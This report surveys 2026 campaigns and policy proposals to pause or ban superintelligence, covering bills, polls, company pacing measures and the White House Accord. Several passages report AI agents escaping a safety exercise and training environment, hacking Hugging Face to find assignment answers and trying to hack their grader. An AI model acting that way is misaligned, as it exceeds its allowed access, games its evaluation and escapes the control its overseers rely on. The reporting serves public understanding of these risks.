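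MIRI spent most of its first two decades on the theory of how to make AI safe. It turned to public persuasion after concluding that the theory would not be ready in time. It wants an international halt, and its staff have drafted a treaty for one. In late 2025 it set out to raise $6 million in its first fundraiser in six years.

PauseAI and Stop AI rely more on protest. PauseAI, founded in the Netherlands in 2023, wants a treaty that pauses the training of the most powerful general AI until people can build it safely and under democratic control. It organises lawful demonstrations, which have been small. About 60 people came to one outside Google DeepMind's London office in June 2025, whereas nearly a million joined the Freeze rally in New York in 1982. Stop AI, in San Francisco, wants a permanent ban on AI that matches human abilities. Its members have blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices,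 and one of its founders went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's in September 2025.

Apart from FLI, these groups have little money compared with their opponents. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by AI investors and executives, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million to spend on candidates who favour light regulation.

### From a six-month pause to a permanent ban

FLI published its first famous letter on 22 March 2023, a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. More than 30,000 people signed it, including Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern machine learning. They asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable" and to "include all key actors", and they asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly (quoted in a bill from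 the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026).

No leading company paused, no government imposed a moratorium, and Musk founded his own AI company that year. The signatories had asked everyone for restraint but could not assure any company that the others would comply. They also did not say how to tell whether one system was more powerful than another.

In October 2025 FLI published its Statement on Superintelligence, calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. More than 100,000 people have signed it, including Bengio; Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel prize for work on neural networks; and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump. *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026) quotes the conditions for lifting the prohibition, which are "broad scientific consensus" that the work will be done "safely and controllably" and "strong public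 buy-in".

These conditions are a minimum, because the prohibition is "not lifted before" they are met and could continue afterwards. The signatories do not say who would judge whether the conditions are met. If consensus means that 90 per cent of specialists agree, slightly more than a tenth could keep the prohibition in place for ever. If it means 60 per cent, governments could lift it while four in ten specialists still expected a disaster.

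The Statement has another gap. Nobody knows exactly how capable a model will be before training it, so a law that forbids only superintelligence might apply too late. A workable ban has to stop developers at some earlier point, which legislators have to choose.

In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Bill on 8 September 2026. It would prohibit "the development, deployment and operation of artificial superintelligence systems", according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). The law firm Pinsent Masons quotes a speech for the bill that presented it as a matter of national sovereignty and compared superintelligence to a "rogue power stationed inside our data centres".

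In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September and published its text on 23 September. The Act is the most detailed of the four proposals and combines a permanent ban with a temporary pause.

| Proposal | What would stop | Who would have to act | When it could end | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
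| 2023 letter | Training of systems "more powerful than GPT-4" | Every AI laboratory, or else governments | After at least six months | Nobody paused |
| 2025 Statement | Development of superintelligence | Not specified | After scientific consensus and public support | No country has prohibited it |
| Sobel's bill | Development and use of superintelligence in Britain | Parliament | When Parliament repeals the law | The government opposes it |
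| Sanders and Casar's ban | Superintelligence, and any system with a "precursor" trait | Congress | When Congress repeals the law | Not law |
| Sanders and Casar's pause | Work on systems trained with 10<sup>25</sup> or more operations | Congress | When a new department has staff and rules | Not law |

### What the American Act would forbid

The sponsors seem to have narrowed their definition of superintelligence within three weeks. The 3 September summary from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that the bill itself covers any system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, as well as any system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment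 of humanity.

Even the narrower version covers much more than AI that far surpasses the best humans at nearly everything. A system slightly better than people at 60 per cent of mental tasks would qualify. How much the definition covered would also depend heavily on whether a court compared the system with an average adult or with an expert in each field.

The pause would apply to systems trained with at least 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of 2023, can perform about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second and might manage 40 per cent of that during training. With 10,000 such chips, a company would reach the threshold in

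10<sup>25</sup> ÷ (10<sup>4</sup> × 4 × 10<sup>14</sup>) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

Outside estimates put GPT-4 at about twice the threshold. The pause would therefore cover every frontier model and many lesser ones.

Stan writes that the pause would begin at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Neither condition requires anyone to show that advanced AI is safe. Congress could prolong the pause by refusing to fund the department, and a president could end it early by having the department set weak rules. After the pause, companies would need a charter to build or sell advanced AI. They would have to submit their plans before developing a system and get approval before releasing it to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

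People who violated the Act could go to prison for up to 20 years. Sanders's office compares this with existing penalties for unlawful work on nuclear weapons. Companies would face what it calls the "corporate death penalty".

The Act tries to stop developers short of superintelligence by listing six "precursor" traits. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) explains that a trait counts if it "could lead to" superintelligence, and that nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of the six. The traits include the ability to:

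- automate AI research or greatly accelerate it;
- help someone design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons;
- deceive humans;
- modify its own functions;
- get round restrictions to hack into computers.

### Would it make today's AI illegal?

Reason, a libertarian magazine, objects that the Act would outlaw AI that companies already sell. When the sponsors introduced the bill, they said that today's models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI", and the Act bans AI that can do either. Reason concedes that people could dispute whether the doubling in Anthropic's pace that METR estimates amounts to "greatly" accelerating research, but points out that the Act covers a system that automates research however much it speeds things up. It adds that the criminal penalties apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones.

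Casar had told reporters in September that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and had expressed excitement about medical breakthroughs. That does not answer the objection, because the ban on precursor traits is separate from the pause. The sponsors' summary suggests a better reply, since it says the new department would "supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities". A company might therefore be able to keep a model after removing its ability to hack. Removing its ability to do AI research would be much harder, because the model needs the same programming and reasoning skills for the ordinary work that customers pay for.

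Reason is probably right about what the bill's wording covers. Whether that is a fault depends on how dangerous one thinks present models are, and someone who believes recursive self-improvement has begun may want this result. But the public might feel misled, because MIRI proposes that people keep today's chatbots, and supporters of a ban often stress that they are not against AI in general. They cannot easily say this while supporting a law that makes it a crime to possess the leading chatbots.

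Casar has since suggested something narrower. In early November, a day after METR published its assessment of Anthropic, Casar posted "Ban RSI" (recursive self-improvement). Casar then told a podcast that a "skinny bill" on the subject would be an important priority for the next Congress and might win Republican support. Such a bill would probably leave most uses of AI alone, but legislators would have to decide how much AI may contribute to AI research, where companies already use it heavily.

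### Support in Parliament and Congress

On 11 September more than 70 MPs and peers asked the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support Sobel's bill and to seek an international agreement during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. They come from all the main parties and include 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service, Robin Butler, but they make up only about 5 per cent of the two houses. By December 2025 more than 100 MPs and peers had supported ControlAI's milder call for binding rules on the most powerful AI, so some of those supporters may be unwilling to go as far as a ban.

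The government replied that the bill was not the right approach. Sobel had introduced it under the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbencher make a short speech for a new law. Such bills rarely pass without the government's help. Its second reading, the first full debate on a bill, was due on 13 November. Five days later, *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026) described a debate still to come as the first of its kind, which suggests that MPs had not debated the bill. Three weeks before that article, *Ben Lake to call for restrictions on advanced AI in Commons debate* (Mansfield, 2026) had reported that Lake, a Plaid Cymru MP, would ask for limits on superintelligence and an international agreement. The government wants Britain to lead the world on AI regulation, but *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) finds it struggling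 to agree on how far the rules should go or which risks they should address.

Canadian lawmakers launched their own campaign in June. ControlAI says it is working with legislators in other countries on similar bans.

Some employees of the companies that the American Act would restrain support it. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) quotes a safety researcher at OpenAI, who said that superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and that "we shouldn't be playing such games." A software engineer at Google DeepMind thought an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome on the present path. Both spoke for themselves, not their employers, but their support makes it harder to dismiss the bill as the work of people who do not understand AI.

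Some people who want stronger regulation oppose the Act. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longstanding critic of the AI companies, has called for an AI agency since 2023. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Marcus, 2026), he would accept a temporary pause, perhaps of several years, but thinks a permanent ban by one country goes too far. The Alliance for Secure AI, which wants an enforceable agreement between Trump and Xi, praised the sponsors but asked for "a more measured approach".

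Republicans controlled Congress when Sanders and Casar introduced the Act, and Fortune considered it unlikely to pass. Trump told the United Nations that month that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". In early December, Sanders called AI a "national emergency" in a Senate speech and again demanded a pause and a ban, as Newsweek reported in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*. By then, more than two months after the Act's introduction, neither chamber had passed it.

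### What people tell pollsters and how they vote

In an October 2026 AP-NORC poll, 64 per cent of American adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing too fast, while 8 per cent said too slowly. In a Quinnipiac poll that September, 73 per cent of respondents said they were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, according to Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI*.

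Neither question was about a ban. Someone who thinks AI is developing too fast might want slower progress, safety tests or simply more help for people who lose their jobs. Quinnipiac's 73 per cent also combines people who are mildly uneasy with people who are frightened. FLI came closer to asking about a ban in its own 2025 survey, in which 64 per cent of Americans said that developers should not build superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never build it. That figure also combines two views, since people who want proof of safety first might eventually accept superintelligence. In a YouGov poll that ControlAI commissioned in Britain in January 2025, 60 per cent supported outlawing AI smarter than humans. Campaign groups paid for both surveys, so the wording probably favoured their position.

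The bigger uncertainty is whether people vote on the issue. Suppose that 64 per cent of voters think AI is developing too fast and 8 per cent think it is developing too slowly. If 1 per cent of the first group and 10 per cent of the second vote on the issue, perhaps because the second group includes people who work in the industry, a candidate who wants to slow AI down gains 0.64 percentage points (64 × 0.01) and loses 0.8 (8 × 0.1). The candidate loses votes overall by siding with a group eight times as large as the other. The nuclear freeze was popular too, but the party that adopted it lost in a landslide.

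Ambitious politicians now seem to think AI matters to voters. In *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*, Wu (2026) quotes Sanders as saying before the midterm elections that "Candidates have got to start talking about it now". Fortune reports that several possible presidential candidates for 2028 rushed out AI plans in September, and that Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed an order to speed up independent oversight of AI companies. But Newsom and the possible candidates proposed regulation rather than a ban, and regulation may be enough to satisfy worried voters.

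### Data centres

In November 2026, Americans voted directly on one part of the AI industry, its data centres. CNBC counted 41 local ballots in ten states on restricting them, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*. Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* reports that the industry won only one, in Harwood, North Dakota.

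The movement against data centres is separate from the campaign to ban superintelligence. Its supporters mostly object to higher electricity bills, heavy water use and air pollution, and they would have much the same complaints if the buildings hosted only films and email. Some of its sympathisers despise the campaign against superintelligence. In *Don't Drink the BAAJA Blast* (2026), the hosts of Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, a podcast that criticises AI companies, welcomed the votes against data centres and complained that leading Democrats had responded by courting "AI safety" grifters.

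Sanders has tried to bring the two movements together. In March 2026, before proposing a ban on superintelligence, he introduced a moratorium on new data centres that would last until Congress passed a law to protect the public from AI. The bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), went to the commerce committee. It cites both of FLI's statements, but Sanders promoted it mainly as protection for working people. The industry's trade group replied that the moratorium would "eliminate hundreds of thousands of high-wage jobs", according to the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) notes that Sanders and Bannon, who agree on little else, both oppose data centres.

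The movement against data centres could help a ban by giving politicians from both parties practice at opposing AI companies and by slowing the growth of compute. The slowdown may not help much, because a company that loses a vote in one county can build in the next, or abroad. Even if training compute stopped growing, better algorithms could keep progress fast, judging by the calculation from Cotra's figures.

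It could also help the campaign only temporarily. If companies generated their own clean power, recycled their water and paid generous local taxes, they would satisfy many of the people who voted against them and could still train larger models. Parents stopped campaigning against nuclear tests once the tests moved underground, although the arms race continued.

### Lessons from genetically modified crops

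Harrison, who estimated how much protest influenced other technologies, also spent 70 to 80 hours in 2023 studying the European campaign against genetically modified crops and surveyed six historians. The campaign got governments to stop approving a profitable technology that powerful companies were ready to sell, which is what campaigners against superintelligence want.

Europeans turned against genetically modified crops quickly. Between 1996 and 1999, opposition rose from 46 to 65 per cent in France, from 51 to 81 per cent in Greece and from 33 to 51 per cent in Britain. The first shipments of modified crops arrived in 1996, the year of the panic over mad cow disease, and scientists announced the cloning of Dolly the sheep the following year. Both events made people more suspicious of what scientists and farmers were doing, though neither had anything to do with modified crops. Several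 governments banned particular crops in 1997, and the big supermarkets removed modified ingredients from their products. By June 1999 five governments were refusing to approve any new modified crop, which produced a moratorium across the European Union. In 2018 European farmers grew less than 0.1 million hectares of these crops, against more than 70 million in the United States.

Harrison drew mixed conclusions for AI. The public was already worried, and small protests could attract a lot of coverage. A few activists dressed as superheroes had done so at the offices of the seed company Monsanto. But hardly any policymakers supported a pause, which Harrison thought outweighed the reasons for optimism and made a pause unlikely in the short run. Harrison advised protesters to talk about injustice instead of probabilities, to look for allies, and not to sabotage chip production. The evidence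 on disruptive protest was mixed, and confrontation might alienate sympathisers inside the AI companies.

Since 2023, a ban has gained political allies, and AI has had something like a trigger event. In July 2026 more than a thousand of OpenAI's agents got onto the internet during a safety exercise and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find answers to their assignment. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover it, according to Sen. Bernie Sanders's office (*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*). Unlike mad cow disease, the incident was directly relevant to what the campaigners fear. The industry's lobbying has grown too. Harrison thought AI companies probably spent no more on lobbying in 2023 than biotechnology companies had in the 1990s, but that is unlikely to be true now.

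Other differences make the precedent less encouraging. Shoppers gained almost nothing from genetically modified food and could buy ordinary food instead, whereas more than a billion people use AI. Each European government could also get most of what it wanted by refusing a crop on its own. A government worried about superintelligence gets much less from acting alone, unless it is the American government, which has authority over the leading companies.

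### What has changed and what has not

In March 2023, the campaigners could only ask companies to pause and governments to step in. By the end of September 2026, a British MP and two members of Congress had each introduced a bill to prohibit superintelligence. Axios described Sanders's announcement as a sign that he saw an audience for much more aggressive policy, even if the bill went nowhere.

It is harder to say how much of this the campaigners caused. ControlAI published the British lawmakers' letter and had spent years briefing lawmakers, so its influence there is fairly clear. In the United States, the sponsors justified their bill mainly by citing the summer's incidents and the companies' own admissions, which would have alarmed some legislators without any campaign. The campaigners' contribution may have been having a proposal ready when legislators wanted one.

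The campaigners' language has also spread to politicians, though not always to the campaigners' advantage. A congressman now uses "RSI", which was specialists' jargon until recently, as a slogan. Trump, who wants America to build superintelligence first, told the United Nations that he would rather say "superintelligence" than "artificial intelligence" because "artificial" makes it sound fake.

No country has prohibited superintelligence, and AI companies are still training more capable models. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 less than seven weeks after Sanders and Casar published their bill. If the bill had become law the day it was published, its pause would have stopped work on the model, and possessing the model might have been a crime because of several abilities that Anthropic advertised.

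## How AI companies and governments have responded to calls for restraint

Campaigners depend on the companies that might build superintelligence, and the governments with power over them, to stop it. In 2026 some of both began to respond. Amodei called for slower progress in September, OpenAI's leaders proposed limits on superintelligence in November, and Britain wants an international agreement on AI in 2027. None of them wants to act alone. A company that slows down by itself gives its competitors time to catch up, and a state that restrains its companies does the same for its rivals.

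### What one company can do alone

In September Amodei proposed three steps. First, each frontier company would let in outside evaluators. Next, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Finally, the democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. He said explicitly that pacing does not mean halting training. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, he feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet by infecting computers and controlling them together, perhaps causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

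Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, which a company can take without anyone else's agreement. Outside evaluators, from organisations such as METR, get much the same access as employees. They check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. According to Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, they will also monitor three figures that the company has begun to publish: how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides up its compute.

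Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Those supervisors have legal powers and a bank can't send them away, whereas Anthropic invited its evaluators and could withdraw the invitation. Anthropic can also limit what the public learns from them, as it did when it redacted much of METR's evidence in October.

On 30 November Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The company wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that no security incident prompted the delay. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", because the leading American companies are rarely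 more than a few months ahead of one another.

A company that delays a new model avoids most of the disadvantage if its competitors delay too. If Anthropic's nearest competitor were twelve weeks behind, for example, a six-week delay by Anthropic alone would halve its lead. If the competitor also waited six weeks, Anthropic would keep its whole lead and lose only six weeks of income from the new model.

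Amodei also wants a law requiring companies to wait 60 to 90 days after training a new frontier model before using it in their own AI research. He compares this to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. Anthropic has adopted an experimental version that lasts only 14 days and applies to models that "advance the frontier", which leaves Anthropic to judge which models do.

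A waiting period before researchers can use a new model would delay progress by less than its full length, because they can keep using the previous model. Suppose research with the old model runs at 80 per cent of the speed possible with the new one. A 60-day wait then sets research back 12 days (60 × 0.2), and a 14-day wait sets it back less than three. These delays add up over successive models. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress to estimate that 60-day waits would delay superintelligence by a total of 126 days, and 14-day waits by 37 days.

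Both waits are much shorter than the extra year or two Amodei hoped to gain. The estimate depends on an uncertain forecast and covers only one of his proposals. Still, any such wait will achieve little if the old model is nearly as good as the new one.

OpenAI took a more drastic step in September, when it paused the training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped from its closed training environment. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the company as saying that the pause came "at a real competitive cost". But OpenAI alone decided what the pause covered and how long it lasted.

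A company can drop a restraint it has set for itself, as Anthropic did in February with its commitment to pause, so none of these measures is a ban.

### Limits that companies would share

Companies could avoid most of the competitive disadvantage of slowing down first by slowing down together, but American competition law generally forbids rivals to agree to hold back their products. Amodei acknowledges that some useful kinds of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need the government's support. Each company would also need a way to check whether the others were cheating. A law could solve both problems in the United States by imposing the same duties on every American developer, though it would not bind foreign ones.

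In his November essay, Amodei outlined such a law. Besides the waiting period, companies would have to assess their models' risks, submit to tests and audits, accept embedded evaluators and pace frontier development more generally. States could pass stricter laws of their own. Companies that obeyed the law could still be sued if their carelessness caused harm. The law would be far stronger than a voluntary promise, but Congress has not passed it, and it would let companies keep improving their models.

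On the same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, proposed in *People must remain in control of the future* that AI companies agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The limits would rise as safety methods and human abilities improved, so the proposal would permit superintelligence in stages. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future, but also that it is imperative to continue building smarter AI. They did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies kept to it, or what would happen to a company that didn't.

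They did suggest a way to measure progress, which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed on 22 November. At each point in a text, a pretrained model assigns a probability to every possible next word fragment. Its loss is the average of −ln *p* over the text, where *p* is the probability it assigned to the fragment that actually came next. Its perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A model with a perplexity of 2 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely fragments.

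OpenAI measures this loss on private code that it keeps out of training. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, its leading model of 2022, and models began to solve open problems in mathematics once the loss fell to about 0.76, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). That is a fall in perplexity from 2.7 to 2.1. Because a small change in loss goes with a large change in ability, a slight measurement error could let a much more capable model through.

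Perplexity has one clear advantage over compute as the basis for a limit, because it reflects improvements in pretraining algorithms. A METR staff member quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) prefers it to compute for this reason. Pachocki accepted some disadvantage in publishing first, since competitors can see from the figures where OpenAI stands.

Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that loss misses much of what makes a model capable, that it is easy to game, and that using it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, which follows pretraining, developers reward a model for outputs that score well. Two OpenAI models from 2024, GPT-4o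 and o1, show how much this can add to capability. By Kaplan's figures, both had a loss of about 0.904, but o1 scored 142.5 on an index of capability and GPT-4o only 127.

If companies limited only perplexity, they could use the saved compute for reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks might be more dangerous. His worry is reasonable, because a model rewarded for high scores may learn to cheat. In July, OpenAI's agents tried to hack the system that graded them.

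In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Vladimir Ivanov tried to estimate how much progress would continue under a cap on perplexity by studying reasoning models whose weights anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, capability rose about half as fast as at the frontier of such models, with a range of 35 to 75 per cent. A cap might therefore halve the speed of progress at best. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading companies' private models, especially if a cap gave their developers a new reason to look for improvements elsewhere.

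These objections do not refute Pachocki's proposal, because he would combine perplexity with other measurements. But perplexity is also hard to compare between companies. Each tests its models on its own private code, so a loss of 0.76 at OpenAI is not equivalent to a loss of 0.76 at Anthropic, although evaluators inside both companies might be able to compare the two. And people are worse than even fairly small models at guessing the next fragment of a text, so perplexity is a poor measure of how far a model exceeds human ability, which is what Altman and Brockman want to limit.

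### Are the companies protecting their own interests?

A leading company can gain from slowing everyone down. If every company waits 60 days, the leader stays ahead, and a smaller company must pay for similar audits from a much smaller income. Amodei presents coordination as a way for companies to gain time for safety without giving up commercial advantage.

Scientific American pointed out that Anthropic had confidentially filed to sell shares only days before it raised the idea of a pause in June. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, accused the big AI companies of joining a "hype train" about recursive self-improvement. In *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, Landymore (2026) mocks Altman for worrying about the speed of AI progress while his own company races to build the technology.

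Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading on the day it announced the waiting period and the delay. Investors evidently did not expect these measures to cost the company much, although share prices move for many reasons, and some investors may have thought a more careful company was a safer investment.

Altman and Brockman respond that cautious companies will be left behind unless there are shared rules. Amodei argues that a company can start a "race to the top". Anthropic attracts researchers partly because of its safety practices, and he asks new recruits to explain this to the companies they turned down, which he says then become much more interested in the same practices. He thinks this works best for the leading company, but admits that leading also speeds up the whole field.

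Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic has to race towards superintelligence to set this example, and that its racing makes others race too. If Anthropic's safety practices are still woefully inadequate, as Mowshowitz believes, getting everyone to copy them does little to make up for a faster race.

Some of Amodei's positions are hard to explain as self-interest. He opposes letting federal law override stricter state laws or protect AI companies from lawsuits, although a company that wanted convenient regulation would welcome both. Anthropic also lost time during the six-week delay that its competitors could use. But the leading company often has both commercial and public-spirited reasons to support the same policy, so its support for rules that bind everybody is weak evidence of which motive is stronger.

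### The White House Accord

On 29 September President Trump and leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and ensures that they don't hack into other systems.
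2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator from outside checks the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and oversees the repairs.

The six signed together, so none had to move first, but the Accord creates no legal duties and sets no limit on how capable their models may become or how fast they may improve. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. A company that ignored it would risk embarrassment and perhaps Trump's displeasure.

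The signatories accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn these measures into law. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei called the Accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as an achievement in its own right. Whether the Accord leads to a law or becomes a reason not to pass one will depend partly on which view prevails in Washington.

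Trump also signed an order that day to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official use, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). If American officials call every chatbot "super intelligence", a treaty that bans superintelligence will need its own careful definition of the term, and opponents will find it easier to claim that the treaty would outlaw ordinary software.

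### The United States, China and Britain

Amodei's third step, coordination with authoritarian governments, may be the most important. Lifland thinks reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China. If that is right, the United States cannot slow down enough by itself without being overtaken. Each country would need good evidence that the other was slowing down too.

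The two governments have agreed on much less than that. During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September, they decided to set up a communication channel for AI incidents, which the White House announced in a separate *Fact Sheet* (2026). If a swarm of American agents accidentally attacked Chinese computers, for example, officials could use the channel to explain before Beijing treated it as a deliberate attack. Each side gives up very little, because neither has to stop building anything. ChinaTechNews' *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) reports that Beijing did not immediately comment on the American announcement.

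Xi said during the visit that AI must develop under human control. That has been China's official position since at least October 2023, when its government issued the Global AI Governance Initiative. The initiative also called for AI systems that people can review and trace, but it does not propose a pause or a ban. It opposes exclusive groups and trade barriers that keep other countries from developing AI, a clear criticism of American controls on chip exports.

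Amodei's plan combines cooperation with China and strict export controls. The controls are meant to preserve an American lead, but they might also convince Beijing that American talk of safety is a way to keep China behind, which would make cooperation harder.

At the United Nations in September, Trump described superintelligence as a contest to win. According to Constantin, Altman told the Security Council that countries should adopt shared standards for frontier AI. Altman could speak only for his company, and neither speech bound any government to act.

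The British government opposes a national ban on superintelligence but hopes to mediate an international agreement on AI. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to agree on a Manchester Compact. It would call for people to be able to intervene in what AI systems do, for countries to report incidents and for independent safety checks, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026). G20 agreements depend on consensus and are not normally legally enforceable, so even a successful compact would probably be a political promise.

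Consensus will be difficult. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), relaying a Politico report, describes American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies, disagreement inside the British government and a tight timetable. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain can take the lead but needs the United States and China to join. A coalition of willing countries without those two might agree more quickly, but it would leave out almost every company close to the frontier.

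| Measure | What it asks for | Who would check | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's delay and 14-day wait | Slower use of new models | Evaluators whom Anthropic invites | None |
| OpenAI's September pause | A temporary stop to work on its most capable models | No outside body named | None |
| OpenAI's shared limits | Proof of safeguards before each step | Not specified | None, a proposal |
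| Amodei's law | Audits, embedded evaluators and a 60- to 90-day wait | Outside auditors and evaluators | Binding if Congress passes it |
| White House Accord | Internal controls, audits and oversight by the board | An outside auditor and a board committee | None |
| US-China channel | Communication about incidents | Each government | A political agreement |
| Manchester Compact | Human intervention, incident reports and safety checks | Independent checkers, not yet specified | Probably none |

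### What caused the change in 2026

Campaigners had been asking for a pause since 2023 without stopping any leading company. Amodei says he changed his mind because of the acceleration of AI research and the Hugging Face attack. He might not have credited campaigners even if they had influenced him, but his account fits the order of events.

The incidents seem to have mattered most. OpenAI paused training after one of its agents escaped, and the Accord's language about hacking followed disclosures by three of its signatories, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Warnings alone had less effect. Basu cites a New York Times report that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A public incident is harder to ignore because customers, reporters and legislators ask about it.

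The companies' own findings help explain why Amodei asked for slower progress as well as better security. A company could respond to a break-in by improving its security, but if AI is also making AI research much faster, those improvements may be out of date within months.

Some of the pressure came from employees. Constantin notes that in July, 1,134 staff at OpenAI and other AI companies signed a call for restraint. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* quotes an open letter that asked for government support to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Amodei used the same phrase two months later. These employees are harder to dismiss than outside protesters because companies need their work and cannot easily replace them.

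Outside campaigners probably had more influence on Britain's plans. In their letter of 11 September, which ControlAI published, MPs and peers asked Burnham for a ban and an international agreement. By 22 September he had said that he would use Britain's G20 presidency to broker a global agreement on AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). He may already have been planning this, since eleven days is a short time to design a foreign policy. If the letter did influence him, it persuaded him to seek an agreement but not a ban.

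## Where the comparison with nuclear weapons holds and where it fails

Comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons are so common that they have become a research subject. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Sophia Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz searched academic databases and the web for articles, preprints and reports in English, then checked their reference lists. Hatz included only works that were mainly about AI, engaged with a nuclear case or theory, and made recommendations. They cover four areas: the early years of a transformative technology, strategy between rival powers, international institutions and agreements, and domestic safety regulation.

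Hatz's main finding is that the comparison can be useful even if the two technologies are not much alike. Nuclear strategy provides concepts that can be adapted to AI. For example, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang turned mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which rivals deter each other from seeking dominance through superintelligence by threatening to attack the infrastructure it needs. Nuclear failures also show what to avoid, such as a plan that seems to lock in one country's lead. And because Bohr and others once proposed radical schemes to governments, people can propose equally radical ones for AI without sounding absurd.

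But a concept can be helpful, and a warning sensible, even if AI turns out quite differently from the bomb. The comparison can help predict whether anyone can stop superintelligence only if the two cases are alike in whatever made nuclear restraint succeed or fail. Hatz's selection also favours scholars who find the comparison worthwhile, because it leaves out works that discuss the analogy without much nuclear history.

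### What has to stop

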